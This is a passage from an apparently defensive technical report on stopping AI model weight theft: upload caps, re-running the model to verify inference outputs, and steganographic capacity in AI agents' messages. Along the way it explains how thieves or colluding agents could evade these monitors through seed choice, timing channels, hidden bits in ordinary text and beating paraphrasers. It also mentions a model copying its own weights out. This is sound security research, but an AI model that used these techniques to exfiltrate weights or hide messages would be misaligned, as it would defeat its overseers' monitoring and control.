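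Anthropic described the controls partly as a way to detect theft. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is stealing the weights. The company expected its limits eventually to be low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they were not that low in 2025. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems.

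In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its limits on uploads made stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It also counted the limits as protection against a model that tries to copy its own weights out, since employees who watch for heavy network use might notice the attempt. Anthropic said its security does not aim to stop states with advanced methods of attack, or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

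The company's next report, in August, still listed the limits among ten main controls, according to a summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of the ten without saying which six. None of these accounts gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot put Anthropic's own numbers into the formula.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter design in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The standard sets out requirements for Security Level 5, which could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Their non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, works with AI companies and wants them to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

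Under the draft, companies would keep the weights of their most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each at a single site. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so the limit would hold even if nobody noticed a theft in progress. Each company would choose its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Thiergart and colleagues state that limiting uploads works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that companies otherwise need other controls. The estimates above suggest that a large public service does not meet this condition. But the draft is mainly about companies that use their models internally to automate AI research, on a network with no outside connections. Such a company has more control over what leaves the enclave. It can move systems that need a lot of data into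 the enclave, remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or send out only summaries of results. It can also have the protected model write high-level plans for experiments and let weaker models outside carry them out.

Under this design, companies could not connect enclaves directly to each other and would have to move anything too large for the cap on encrypted disks or other physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They mention a speculative workaround in which sites exchange training updates once a day by physical delivery.

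### What the cap does not cover

A limiter that counts bytes does not count the information encoded in their timing. Greenblatt mentions this channel and thinks defenders can keep it negligible, though perhaps only if the thief has not taken over the computers that operate the cable. Lampson's remedy for signals in system load would apply here too. The cable could carry packets of a fixed size at fixed times, even when there is nothing to send.

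The cap also does little to protect smaller files. Some companies adapt a public model to a particular task by adding their own LoRA, a small set of extra weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues calculate that a 100 MB LoRA would take only 2.4 hours to leave an organisation that sends out 1 GB a day.

A thief may not need to move the weights. Greenblatt points out that someone who controls the servers could run the model there and take only its answers. He considers this less harmful than losing the weights, because the company can still discover the intruder and cut off access, but he thinks it could cause huge problems.

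Someone could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold several terabytes. Greenblatt suggests a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He concedes that a storage device without metal might still get past the searches, but he considers it a big gain to force thieves to attempt a physical theft. The SL5 draft's rule for large transfers complicates this plan, because it would sometimes give staff a legitimate reason to take encrypted copies of the weights out of the building.

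An upload limit protects only the copy of the weights on the cluster where it is applied. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering its main models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic's are probably not safe from corporate spies at those companies. The general point is sound, since a thief needs only one copy. The conclusion about Anthropic is less certain because it depends on an outsider's judgement of the hosts' security. But according to rud.is, Anthropic itself said in August that protecting the weights was becoming harder as it added computing capacity from providers whose security varied.

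## Re-running the model to check its outputs

A company cannot stop a captured server from sending answers to customers, but it can check whether those answers are the ones its model would have written. The perplexity filter that Karvonen proposed, which flags improbable text, is a simple check of this kind. If the filter's language model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

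exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and less predictable text scores higher.

A thief can still hide data in ordinary-looking sentences. Readers argued that compressing the text would limit leaks more reliably than testing whether it looks compressible. Someone replied that the filter at least forces the thief to send less data per token, but didn't give figures for how much less.

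*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper on captured inference servers, proposes a much stricter check than the perplexity filter. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. Together, the question and the seed almost completely determine what an honest server writes. A second, trusted server can therefore run the same model on the same question with the same seed and flag any token that an honest server would have been unlikely to send.

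### From the log to the alarm

The check has four steps:

1. The company's API server, which passes messages between customers and the inference servers, logs every question, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random. A sample is enough because a thief who wants terabytes has to doctor a great many answers.
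3. The verification server runs the model on each record and scores how likely an honest server was to send each token.
4. If the scores are bad enough, the security team investigates.

The verification server feeds the question and the logged answer through the model together, in a single pass called prefill. This shows which token the model would have picked at each position, given the logged text before it. If the server wrote the answer again from the beginning, a single mismatch, such as "the cat sat beside" where the log has "the cat sat on", would make everything after it differ too. Prefill handles many tokens in parallel, so it typically processes three to ten times as many per second as a server that is writing an answer.

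Other ways of checking a server are either too slow or too weak for this purpose. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the scoring method, discusses cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model. One such system needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. A server can also send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer, but this proves only that the model processed the text. A thief could write any text, run the model on it afterwards and send the matching fingerprint.

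Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to respond to an alarm. It could slow down the customers or machines that produce the most suspicious tokens, isolate a server, or contact the customers involved. It could also hold back every answer until it passes the check, and have the model regenerate any that fail. They advise treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of theft, because ordinary software faults can cause the same mismatches.

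Re-running the model can also reveal faults in how it is being served, so companies have a reason to build the system even if nobody ever tries to steal from them. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the company's servers from picking the most likely tokens, so that some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. In their own tests, they needed only 300 tokens of output to tell almost perfectly whether a server was secretly running a cheaper, less precise copy of a model.

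### Why honest servers disagree

Two honest servers can produce different text. If their text were always identical, a simple comparison would reveal even a single token changed by a thief. The differences arise because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the calculations matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

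Graphics processors keep more digits than this, but they add up a great many numbers. The order in which they add them can depend on the type of processor, the software and how many requests the server is handling at that moment. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, a tiny difference in these sums can also change which parts handle the token.

These errors rarely change the text, because they have to tip a close contest between two tokens. Many servers choose tokens by a method called Gumbel-Max sampling. The model first gives each possible token *i* a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The software then adds a random number *g*ᵢ, which the seed fixes, multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature. It picks the token with the highest total:

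ℓᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ.

The table gives an invented example at a temperature of 1, in which the model has to continue "the cat sat".

| Token | Random number from the seed | Total on the inference server | Total on the verification server |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.300 | 2.004 + 0.300 = **2.304** | 1.999 + 0.300 = 2.299 |
| beside | 0.400 | 1.901 + 0.400 = 2.301 | 1.903 + 0.400 = **2.303** |
| under | 0.100 | 0.500 + 0.100 = 0.600 | 0.501 + 0.100 = 0.601 |

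Both machines use the same random numbers, but small rounding errors in the logits lead one machine to pick "on" and the other "beside". Errors this small could not have produced "under". Other software lays the tokens out along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one at a random point. With that method, rounding errors can change the pick only if the point falls close to a boundary between two tokens.

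Karvonen and colleagues found that when two servers used the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and there were usually only two or three candidates when they differed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues later measured mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens on four models. Even at these low rates, between 41% and 87% of the honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so a check can't require perfect agreement.

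Re-running a prompt may produce more variation on a commercial service than in a laboratory. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points in the answers had only one continuation, 5% had two and 0.2% had more. When they ran a Llama model on their own equipment, 99.8% of the points had only one continuation.

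The score therefore has to forgive close contests and punish the rest. Let Δ be the gap, on the verification server, between the total of the winning token and the total of the token that the customer received. In the form that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use, the score is

ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where σ is the assumed size of the noise in each total and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Φ gives the chance that noise of that size would reverse a gap of Δ. In the example, "on" trails "beside" by only 0.004 and gets almost the best possible score, while "under" trails by 1.702. The smaller the noise that the verifier assumes, the worse "under" scores.

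### The exfiltration game

Rinberg and colleagues model the problem as a game between a thief and a warden. The thief's program on the captured server and the accomplice outside can agree on codes and share secret keys in advance. The program receives a random *n*-bit message, which represents the weights, and must get it to the accomplice.

The game lasts for *M* rounds. In each round, the accomplice submits a question and a seed, and the program returns either an honest answer or a doctored one. The warden may inspect the answer and raise an alarm, but has a fixed budget for both inspections and alarms. Alarms are limited because a company cannot investigate endless false ones. The warden wins by raising an alarm on a doctored answer within budget. The warden also wins if the accomplice fails to reconstruct the whole message.

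To limit what the thief can send, Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens that the warden would accept at each position. If that set is *A*, the token can carry at most

log₂ |*A*| bits,

where |*A*| is the number of tokens in the set. The limit for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so a 100-token answer with two acceptable tokens at two positions, and one everywhere else, can carry at most two bits. Like the capacity of an older covert channel, this limit holds whatever code the thief uses.

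Limits on individual answers also limit the thief's chance of winning. Let *C* be the number of bits that all the answers together can carry without raising an alarm, and *I* the number of inspections. The chance is then at most about

(*M* − *I*)/*M* + 2^(*C* − *n*) + *F*.

The first term covers the case where the thief puts the entire message into one answer and the warden doesn't inspect it. The abstract game allows this, although no real answer could hold a terabyte. The second term is the chance of guessing the part of the message that the answers could not carry, and this chance halves with every missing bit. *F* is the chance that false alarms use up the alarm budget before the warden reaches the doctored answer. It shrinks rapidly as inspections increase, provided honest answers cause alarms less often than the budget allows.

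### Three theorems about the leak rate

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on how many bits per token a thief can send undetected. The limits differ mainly in what the thief knows about the seed.

The most general theorem assumes that both the captured server and the accomplice know the seed, and that both know which answers an honest server might give. The warden calculates how improbable each answer is, given the seed, and flags it if this comes to more than *r* bits per token. An answer of *L* tokens then passes only if its probability is at least 2^(−*rL*). Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so no more than 2^(*rL*) answers can pass. Choosing among them conveys at most *rL* bits, or

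*r* bits per token.

The real limit can be lower, since there may be far fewer acceptable answers than this. Rinberg and colleagues expect that a skilled thief could get close to it. The theorem gives no useful figure for how often a strict threshold would flag honest answers, so that rate has to be measured.

The next theorem covers a server that cannot search through many possible answers for one that suits it. It has three conditions:

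- The random numbers for each token depend on the tokens already written.
- A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, produces them with a secret key that the thief does not have.
- The server can request only a limited quantity of these numbers, in proportion to the length of the answer. A company could enforce this by requiring a minimum writing speed, which leaves no time for a long search.

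Let *p* be the chance that the warden would accept more than one token at a position, and *q* the number it would accept there. With high probability, the thief can then send at most

(*p* + ε) log₂ *q* bits per token,

where ε is any small positive number. The reasoning is that only about a fraction *p* of the positions offer a choice, and a server with little time to search cannot find an answer with many more. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 2, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, a service that writes 1 TB of text a day, at 2 bytes per token, would take more than two years to leak 1 TB of weights.

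The value of 0.02 is optimistic because it is roughly the share of tokens on which honest servers disagree. The warden must also accept a second token whenever two tokens score almost equally, even if the servers agree. The true *p* depends on how strict the warden is.

The remaining theorem restricts the server further. A trusted system keeps the hash key and releases the random numbers for one token only after the server has committed to the previous one, so the server cannot look ahead at all. The seed must also be longer than the answer. Rinberg and colleagues present this as their strongest bound and the limited-search bound as slightly weaker. Their formula for it is

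log₂ *q* − h(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(*q* − 1),

where h is the entropy of a lopsided coin, as in Shannon's example. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2 this gives about 0.86 bits per token, some 43 times the supposedly weaker limit. The formula also gives one full bit per token when *p* is 0, although a server that never has a choice cannot send anything.

The formula comes from a general theorem about noisy channels in the same paper. The theorem describes a channel whose symbols are completely random with a certain probability, but its formula is the standard one for a channel whose symbols are wrong with that probability. The difference matters because a two-symbol channel that is wrong 98% of the time is very informative, since the receiver can reverse every symbol. Preventing the server from looking ahead should slow a thief, so a tighter limit is plausible, but the printed formula does not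 give one.

### How much could still leak

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B. They had the models answer 500 prompts with up to 500 tokens each, which produced about 250,000 honest tokens. They scored these tokens to see how many each threshold would wrongly flag, and counted how many alternatives the warden would have accepted, but they did not simulate a thief.

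The likelihood score turned out to have a flaw. On Qwen3-30B it rated about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens as suspicious as a token can be. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, which ranks the tokens by the model's logits before the random numbers come in. The two tests together give each token one of three labels:

- A token is "safe" if its likelihood score passes the threshold.
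- A token is "suspicious" if its score fails but it is among the model's top few choices, for example the top eight. It can then carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
- A token is "dangerous" if its score fails and it ranks lower.

On Qwen3-30B, this check reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or less than 0.09 bits per token. The maximum, about 17 bits per token, is what a thief could send by choosing freely from the model's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The check was only slightly less effective with longer prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

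The paper's abstract gives the false positive rate for this result as 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The lower figure is almost certainly the intended one, because the paper's graphs show the rate in percent and a missing percent sign would explain the figure in the abstract. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which describes equipment for checking compliance with international agreements on AI, also gives the rate as one token in 10,000. The rate counts only honest tokens that the check labels "dangerous", not those it labels "suspicious".

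For a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, a leak of 0.5% is 5 GB a day. Stealing 1 TB of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the weights first by a factor of 16 would reduce this to about 12 days, and a factor of 100 would reduce it to about two.

The 200-fold slowdown is also measured against a crude thief, one who picks freely from the whole vocabulary. Such a thief would send gibberish, which a perplexity filter would catch. If a more careful thief could hide one bit per token in natural text, the theft would take 16 days without the check and a little over six months with it, a slowdown of only about twelvefold.

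In other respects, the estimate may overstate the risk. It assumes that the accomplice knows the seed and can reproduce the model's probabilities outside the cluster. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this is possible if, for example, the thief has already stolen a smaller model and is using it to smuggle out a larger one. Without such knowledge, the thief would probably leak far less. But the measurements come from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues concede that an attacker might find prompts and settings that leave more tokens to choose from.

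The total leak depends on the size of the service as much as on the leak per token. Cankaya and colleagues round the leak up to 0.1 bits per token and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each writing 2,000 tokens per second. The cluster could leak about 40 million bits per second, enough to send out 1 TB in under three days. The two estimates are consistent because this cluster would write about 69 TB of text a day at 2 bytes per token, much more than the earlier estimates of what OpenAI sends out. The leak would be this fast only if every GPU were writing at full speed and the thief controlled all of them.

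### Telling a thief from noise

Even with a false positive rate of 0.01% per token, a server that writes 50,000 honest tokens has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one "dangerous" label, if errors are independent. Rinberg and colleagues don't say how to combine the evidence from many tokens, because no single rule suits every case. A thief might spread the data thinly over many users or concentrate it on one machine.

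Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers. It also never caught a simulated thief who did not know the seed. This thief chose only among the model's most likely tokens, so the substitutions were suspicious but never dangerous, whereas honest sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token.

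On Qwen3-30B, this thief could send an estimated 0.12 bits per token, more than Rinberg and colleagues' limit of 0.09. The threshold in this test may differ from the one behind that limit, but the limit still seems to hold only if the company also acts on suspicious tokens.

Their alternative is to add up weak evidence over many answers. The monitor first learns, from answers that the company knows to be honest, how often an answer contains a mismatch wider than a given gap. Call a cautious estimate of this rate *b*. The monitor then keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each new answer it multiplies the score by

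1 + λ(*x* − *b*),

where *x* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not. The number λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor has to choose it before it sees the answer. A mismatch raises the score and an answer without one lowers it.

For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest server ever triggers this alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long monitoring continues. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating *b*, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. In the full version, the monitor averages seven of these scores, each for a different size of gap.

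In every simulated sequence, this monitor caught the thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could imitate honest noise more closely. The monitor caught some of these leaks, but within 250 answers it missed others that sent at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. It did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest answers were the noisiest, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

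The tests used only 250 answers per model in each setting. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reshuffled these into 1,000 sequences, so the sequences are not independent trials. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if customers keep asking the same kinds of questions and the company doesn't change its software or hardware. After any such change, the monitor may need to learn from new honest answers. The simulated accomplice also had data about the model's token probabilities, which several leading companies do not offer customers. Withholding these data would block the codes in the test, but not slower codes that need only the text.

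### Removing the noise

A thief can hide data in the differences between honest servers' outputs, so the most direct remedy is to make those outputs identical. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one model 1,000 times on the same input without any random choices and got 80 different answers. They then showed that software which always adds numbers in the same order can eliminate much of this variation on fixed hardware. The warden could then require a server's output to match the re-run exactly.

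Karvonen and colleagues doubt that exactly reproducing outputs will replace statistical checks, because real services mix different processors and software. Cankaya and colleagues are more hopeful, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in 2026 that gives reproducible results for a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. They suggest that operators log everything that affects rounding, including which requests a server handled together. The verifier could then repeat the calculation on identical hardware, or imitate that hardware in software.

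Cankaya and colleagues also suggest moving the final choice of token from the server to a separate device. The server would send the device its 50 or so best candidates, and the device would add a little random noise to their scores and pick one. The noise would mask any signal in the last digits of the scores. They estimate that this would add only microseconds per token, but they have not built it.

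### What the check takes for granted

All these limits apply only to the text of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume there are no side channels, and they count deliberate signals through timing or power use as side channels. Their assumption therefore excludes the hardware timing channels that evaluators in the 1990s found hardest to close. They advise companies to send replies at a steady pace and pad them to standard lengths, but their theorems do not cover a server that can vary the pace or length of its replies.

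Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of some of the channels this leaves out. They consider a device that collects outgoing packets and releases them every 10 milliseconds. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, up to 625,000 small packets fit into each interval, so a sender who varied their number could send about 19 bits per interval, or 1,900 bits per second. Leaking 1 TB that way would take more than 130 years. The order in which packets from different customers leave could carry far more, so the device would also have to fix the order and the number of packets for each connection. A server could also signal by pretending to fail partway through an answer, but they estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day for 200,000 GPUs. They expect the text to remain by far the largest channel once such a device is in place.

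The verification server also needs protection, because its verdicts must be reliable and it holds its own copy of the weights, which an attacker could steal. It is easier to defend than an inference server because it can be slow and only has to send out verdicts, so the company can severely restrict its output. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a separate team could run it, or that it could use a copy of the code from before the break-in.

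The log must match the data that the cluster actually sends out. Otherwise, a compromised server could log the correct output and send the customer an altered one. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would address this by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic crossing the cluster's boundary. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matches the hash. The choice of which records to check must also stay secret, because a thief who could predict it would alter only the others.

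Rinberg and colleagues contradict themselves about who may choose the seed. Their main description of the threat and the rules of the game both let the outside accomplice choose it, but an appendix requires that no adversary can choose or influence it. The stricter rule is essential for the captured server, which could otherwise try several seeds and send a message through its choice, while each answer still matched its logged seed perfectly. Letting the accomplice choose the seed is less dangerous, because this sends information into the cluster rather than out of it. But the thief could still benefit by looking for combinations of prompt and seed that leave the server unusually many acceptable tokens. The appendix also requires settings such as temperature to be fixed, though many services let customers adjust them.

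Finally, the tests cover only servers that write one token at a time with a single model. Many commercial services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, even if the large model would have picked another. Rinberg and colleagues say their method can be adapted to speculative decoding, but that these looser versions could let more information through unless the verifier also checks the small model's drafts.

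## Hidden capacity in agents' messages

Re-running a model works as a check because the defender knows almost exactly what an honest server would have written. A company monitoring messages between AI agents often can't predict an honest message this well, because the agents may belong to different firms and may have read documents the company has never seen. The company then has to judge from the message alone whether it is ordinary and, if it only looks ordinary, how much information it could hide.

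### Telling altered messages from innocent ones

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, builds on a puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a hidden message. Cachin treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent prisoner writes the letter x, and Q(x) the probability that a prisoner with something to hide writes it. The relative entropy, or divergence, measures how far apart the two are:

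D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

If D is zero, prisoners who hide messages write each possible letter exactly as often as innocent prisoners do, and the warden can only guess. If D is small, no test works well on a single letter. For instance, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D).

Suppose an innocent agent opens its messages with "Hi" and "Hello" equally often, while a signalling agent uses "Hi" 60% of the time. The divergence is about 0.03 bits, so this cautious warden would catch at most 2% of the altered messages. But the divergences of independent messages add up. If the warden accepts a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's chance of missing the signal falls exponentially with the number of messages. A sender who wants to use the channel for months therefore has to match the innocent frequencies very closely.

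Encryption alone does not hide the presence of a secret message. In Cachin's example, innocent messages are strings of bits that always contain an even number of 1s. If a sender hides a perfectly encrypted bit but leaves an odd number of 1s, an observer can always detect the hidden message, even though they can't read it.

The measure depends on how well the warden knows P. By Cachin's definition, encrypted text is perfectly hidden if innocent messages are random bits, but he points out that no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) raises a harder problem for language models. To learn what innocent reasoning looks like, an analyst needs samples that contain nothing hidden, but picking them requires the test the analyst is trying to build. Normal reasoning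 also differs between models, so samples from one may not suit another. The same difficulty affects agents' messages whenever the monitor cannot re-run the agent that wrote them.

### How much ordinary text can hide

A careful sender can avoid detection by hiding information only in choices that innocent writers make at random. If "Hi" and "Hello" are equally common, an agent can use a random-looking secret bit to choose between them without changing how often either appears.

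Entropy limits how far this can go. A receiver cannot learn more bits from a text than the text's entropy, and a perfectly hidden message must have the same entropy as innocent text because it follows the same frequencies. If a message has *n* tokens with an average of *H* bits of free choice each, then

hidden bits ≤ *nH*.

Rinberg and colleagues list this as a well-known result. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) refines it for language models. The receiver sees the text but not the tokens, and different token sequences can produce the same text. The limit is therefore the entropy of the text, which may be slightly lower than that of the tokens.

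Senders can come close to this ceiling, so a defender should not count on hidden messages staying far below it. Cachin showed that a sender can approach *nH* over a long series of independent messages, even without knowing in advance how often each message occurs in innocent traffic. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended the result to sources in which each symbol can depend on a limited number of earlier ones. For text from language models, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports a method that uses about 100% of the available entropy.

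Take a message of 200 tokens with 1 bit of free choice per token. It can hide about

200 × 1 = 200 bits,

or 25 bytes. That is enough for three of the 64-bit encryption keys from Gligor's example, with 8 bits to spare. Sending a terabyte of model weights this way would take 40 billion messages. The verdict on a loan application would use up one of the 200 bits.

One bit per token is a realistic figure for a small model writing freely. In *L² · M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write 2,200 responses to a request for a humorous story in the style of a Shakespeare play. Entropy averaged about 1.15 bits per token, which would allow 230 bits in 200 tokens. About 40% of the tokens offered no choice, and the rest averaged 1.93 bits.

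An agent that reports on routine work probably has less freedom in its choice of words than one that writes comic plays. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) notes that modern language models predict tokens with less entropy, which leaves less room to hide data. A defender would have to measure the entropy, *H*, for the agents and tasks in question.

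The ceiling does not apply to senders who are willing to send odd-looking messages. The crude thief of the previous section is the extreme case, picking tokens freely and sending gibberish. A more careful sender can still increase its rate by accepting a higher divergence, which raises the risk of detection.

Setting an agent's temperature to zero makes it always pick its most likely token, but its messages can still have hidden capacity. The ceiling depends on what the monitor cannot predict, and the agent's wording can vary with inputs that the monitor has not seen. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) argue in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that a model can compute random-looking numbers from its inputs, without an outside source of randomness, as long as the inputs are sufficiently unusual.

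### What rewriting removes

A monitor can also rewrite each message before delivering it. This destroys any signal in the sender's exact words, even one the monitor could not have detected. But the rewrite has to preserve the meaning, so a sender with a choice about what to say can still hide a signal in that choice.

To separate the two, Motwani and colleagues describe writing as a process with two steps. The agent first chooses a meaning and then chooses words for it. If each text has only one meaning, the entropy divides in the same way:

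H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording, given the meaning).

They call the first term the semantic entropy. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning but picks new words without regard to the old ones. The sender's wording then carries nothing, so the capacity that remains is

C ≤ H(meaning).

Suppose the 200-bit message reports on four jobs that the agent could have done in any order. If all 24 orders are equally likely and the agent had no other choice about the content, the semantic entropy is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Perfect rewriting would remove the other 195 bits. The 4.6 bits that remain are far too few to encode an encryption key, but more than enough to encode a yes-or-no secret.

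The monitor could go further and change the order of the jobs, but the report might then be false. Motwani and colleagues point out that an agent's order of work may depend on events that the monitor cannot observe. The monitor then cannot tell whether the agent chose the order for practical reasons or as a signal. Changing a message's meaning can also harm the agents' work, because they then have different records of what they have told each other.

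The theorem's brief proof leaves a gap. Motwani and colleagues define capacity as a maximum over every way a sender could use the channel, but they calculate semantic entropy from the meanings the model normally chooses. If an honest agent reports "no problems" 99 times in 100, the semantic entropy of each report is only 0.08 bits, as for the lopsided coin in the first section. A dishonest agent could report problems half the time and send a full bit per report. A monitor would probably notice so many problems, so the bound is reasonable for a sender that must look normal. If the sender doesn't have to look normal, the limit is the logarithm of the number of meanings the monitor lets through.

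Motwani and colleagues expect real senders to fall short of the bound, partly because language is ambiguous. "She has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor. But real paraphrasers are imperfect too, and may keep some of the original phrasing. Motwani and colleagues also cite work by Baranchuk showing that error correction can protect even perfectly hidden messages against simple paraphrasing.

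Tests of actual rewriting support both sides of this argument. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid 104 messages in the choice of synonyms in text from two small open models. Rewriting every text with a deterministic method, which always gives the same output for the same input, kept the receiver from recovering the full message in 103 of the 104 cases. When a detector set to limit false alarms decided which texts to rewrite, the defence stopped only one message. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 innocent texts. The rewriting was equally good in all three setups, so protection depended almost entirely on how often the system used it. Dimgba and Williams add that a receiver who cannot recover the full message may still learn something useful.

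Experience can also help agents get around a paraphraser. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing disrupted a channel that current agents had already formed. But all three pairs whose messages were paraphrased from the start still learned to pass on a secret value.

### A checkpoint for outgoing messages

The most direct published use of covert-channel analysis on agents' messages is the monitor designed and tested in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026). The paper assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and when, for example through instructions planted in a web page the agent has read. The attacker knows how the monitor works but has not taken over the computer that runs it, so the monitor is part of the trusted computing base.

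Metere aims to make every channel too slow to leak a password or a customer record at a useful rate, and to measure the capacity that remains. Metere does not try to prove that secrets can't leak, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint, where up to ten stages examine it in a fixed order. Each stage can pass the message, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. Later stages work on the rewritten text, delays add up, and any cancellation is final. If a stage that can block messages crashes, the monitor cancels the message.

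The first stage normalises the text by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets, and standardising spacing and the fields of structured data. This changes nothing that a human reader would miss. The next stages block passwords and other marked secrets, look for blocks of encoded data, and flag messages that repeat an earlier one with only cosmetic changes. These stages run before any heavier rewriting so that they can check what the agent was trying to send.

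The rewriting stages then remove choices that affect a message's appearance or wording. One standardizes repeated spaces and punctuation marks. Another replaces each synonym on its list with a single chosen word, and standardizes contractions and the use of active or passive voice. Operators can instead have a language model rephrase the whole message. In Motwani and colleagues' terms, these rewrites reduce the entropy of the wording without changing the semantic entropy.

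The language model can remove patterns of phrasing that no list of rules would cover, but instructions in the message may mislead it. If the model is unavailable, the message goes out without this rewriting, which is an exception to the monitor's general rule of blocking when something fails.

The monitor also keeps an allowance of hidden bits for each destination. It works like the token bucket for uploads, except that only suspicious content uses up the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. For example, a block of *n* characters in base64, a common encoding, can carry at most 6*n* bits. If the allowance held 600 bits and refilled at 1 bit per second, a 100-character block would use it all, and the next such block would have to wait ten minutes. These figures are only an illustration, as Metere leaves the rate to the operator.

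Metere describes the charges as deliberate overestimates, which is true for encoded blocks that the scanner recognises, but a message hidden in ordinary sentences looks like any other text. To be safe against every code, the monitor would have to charge each message for all the information its choice of words could carry. The 200-token message above would then be charged 200 bits even if it was innocent, and normal conversation would soon exhaust the budget. If one accomplice can watch several destinations, their budgets add up.

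The checkpoint covers only the text of a message. Interactive elements and the technical data attached to messages take other routes and need their own checkpoints. Images and sound do too, and the monitor has separate filters for them. These filters alter every file that lacks a valid digital signature from an approved program, such as one that draws charts. Metere chose signatures because no classifier can reliably tell real sound from data converted into audible tones. A signature shows where a file came from, but not that it is harmless. If an attacker subverts an approved program, the program can keep signing files until someone restarts it.

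### Random delay and fixed schedules

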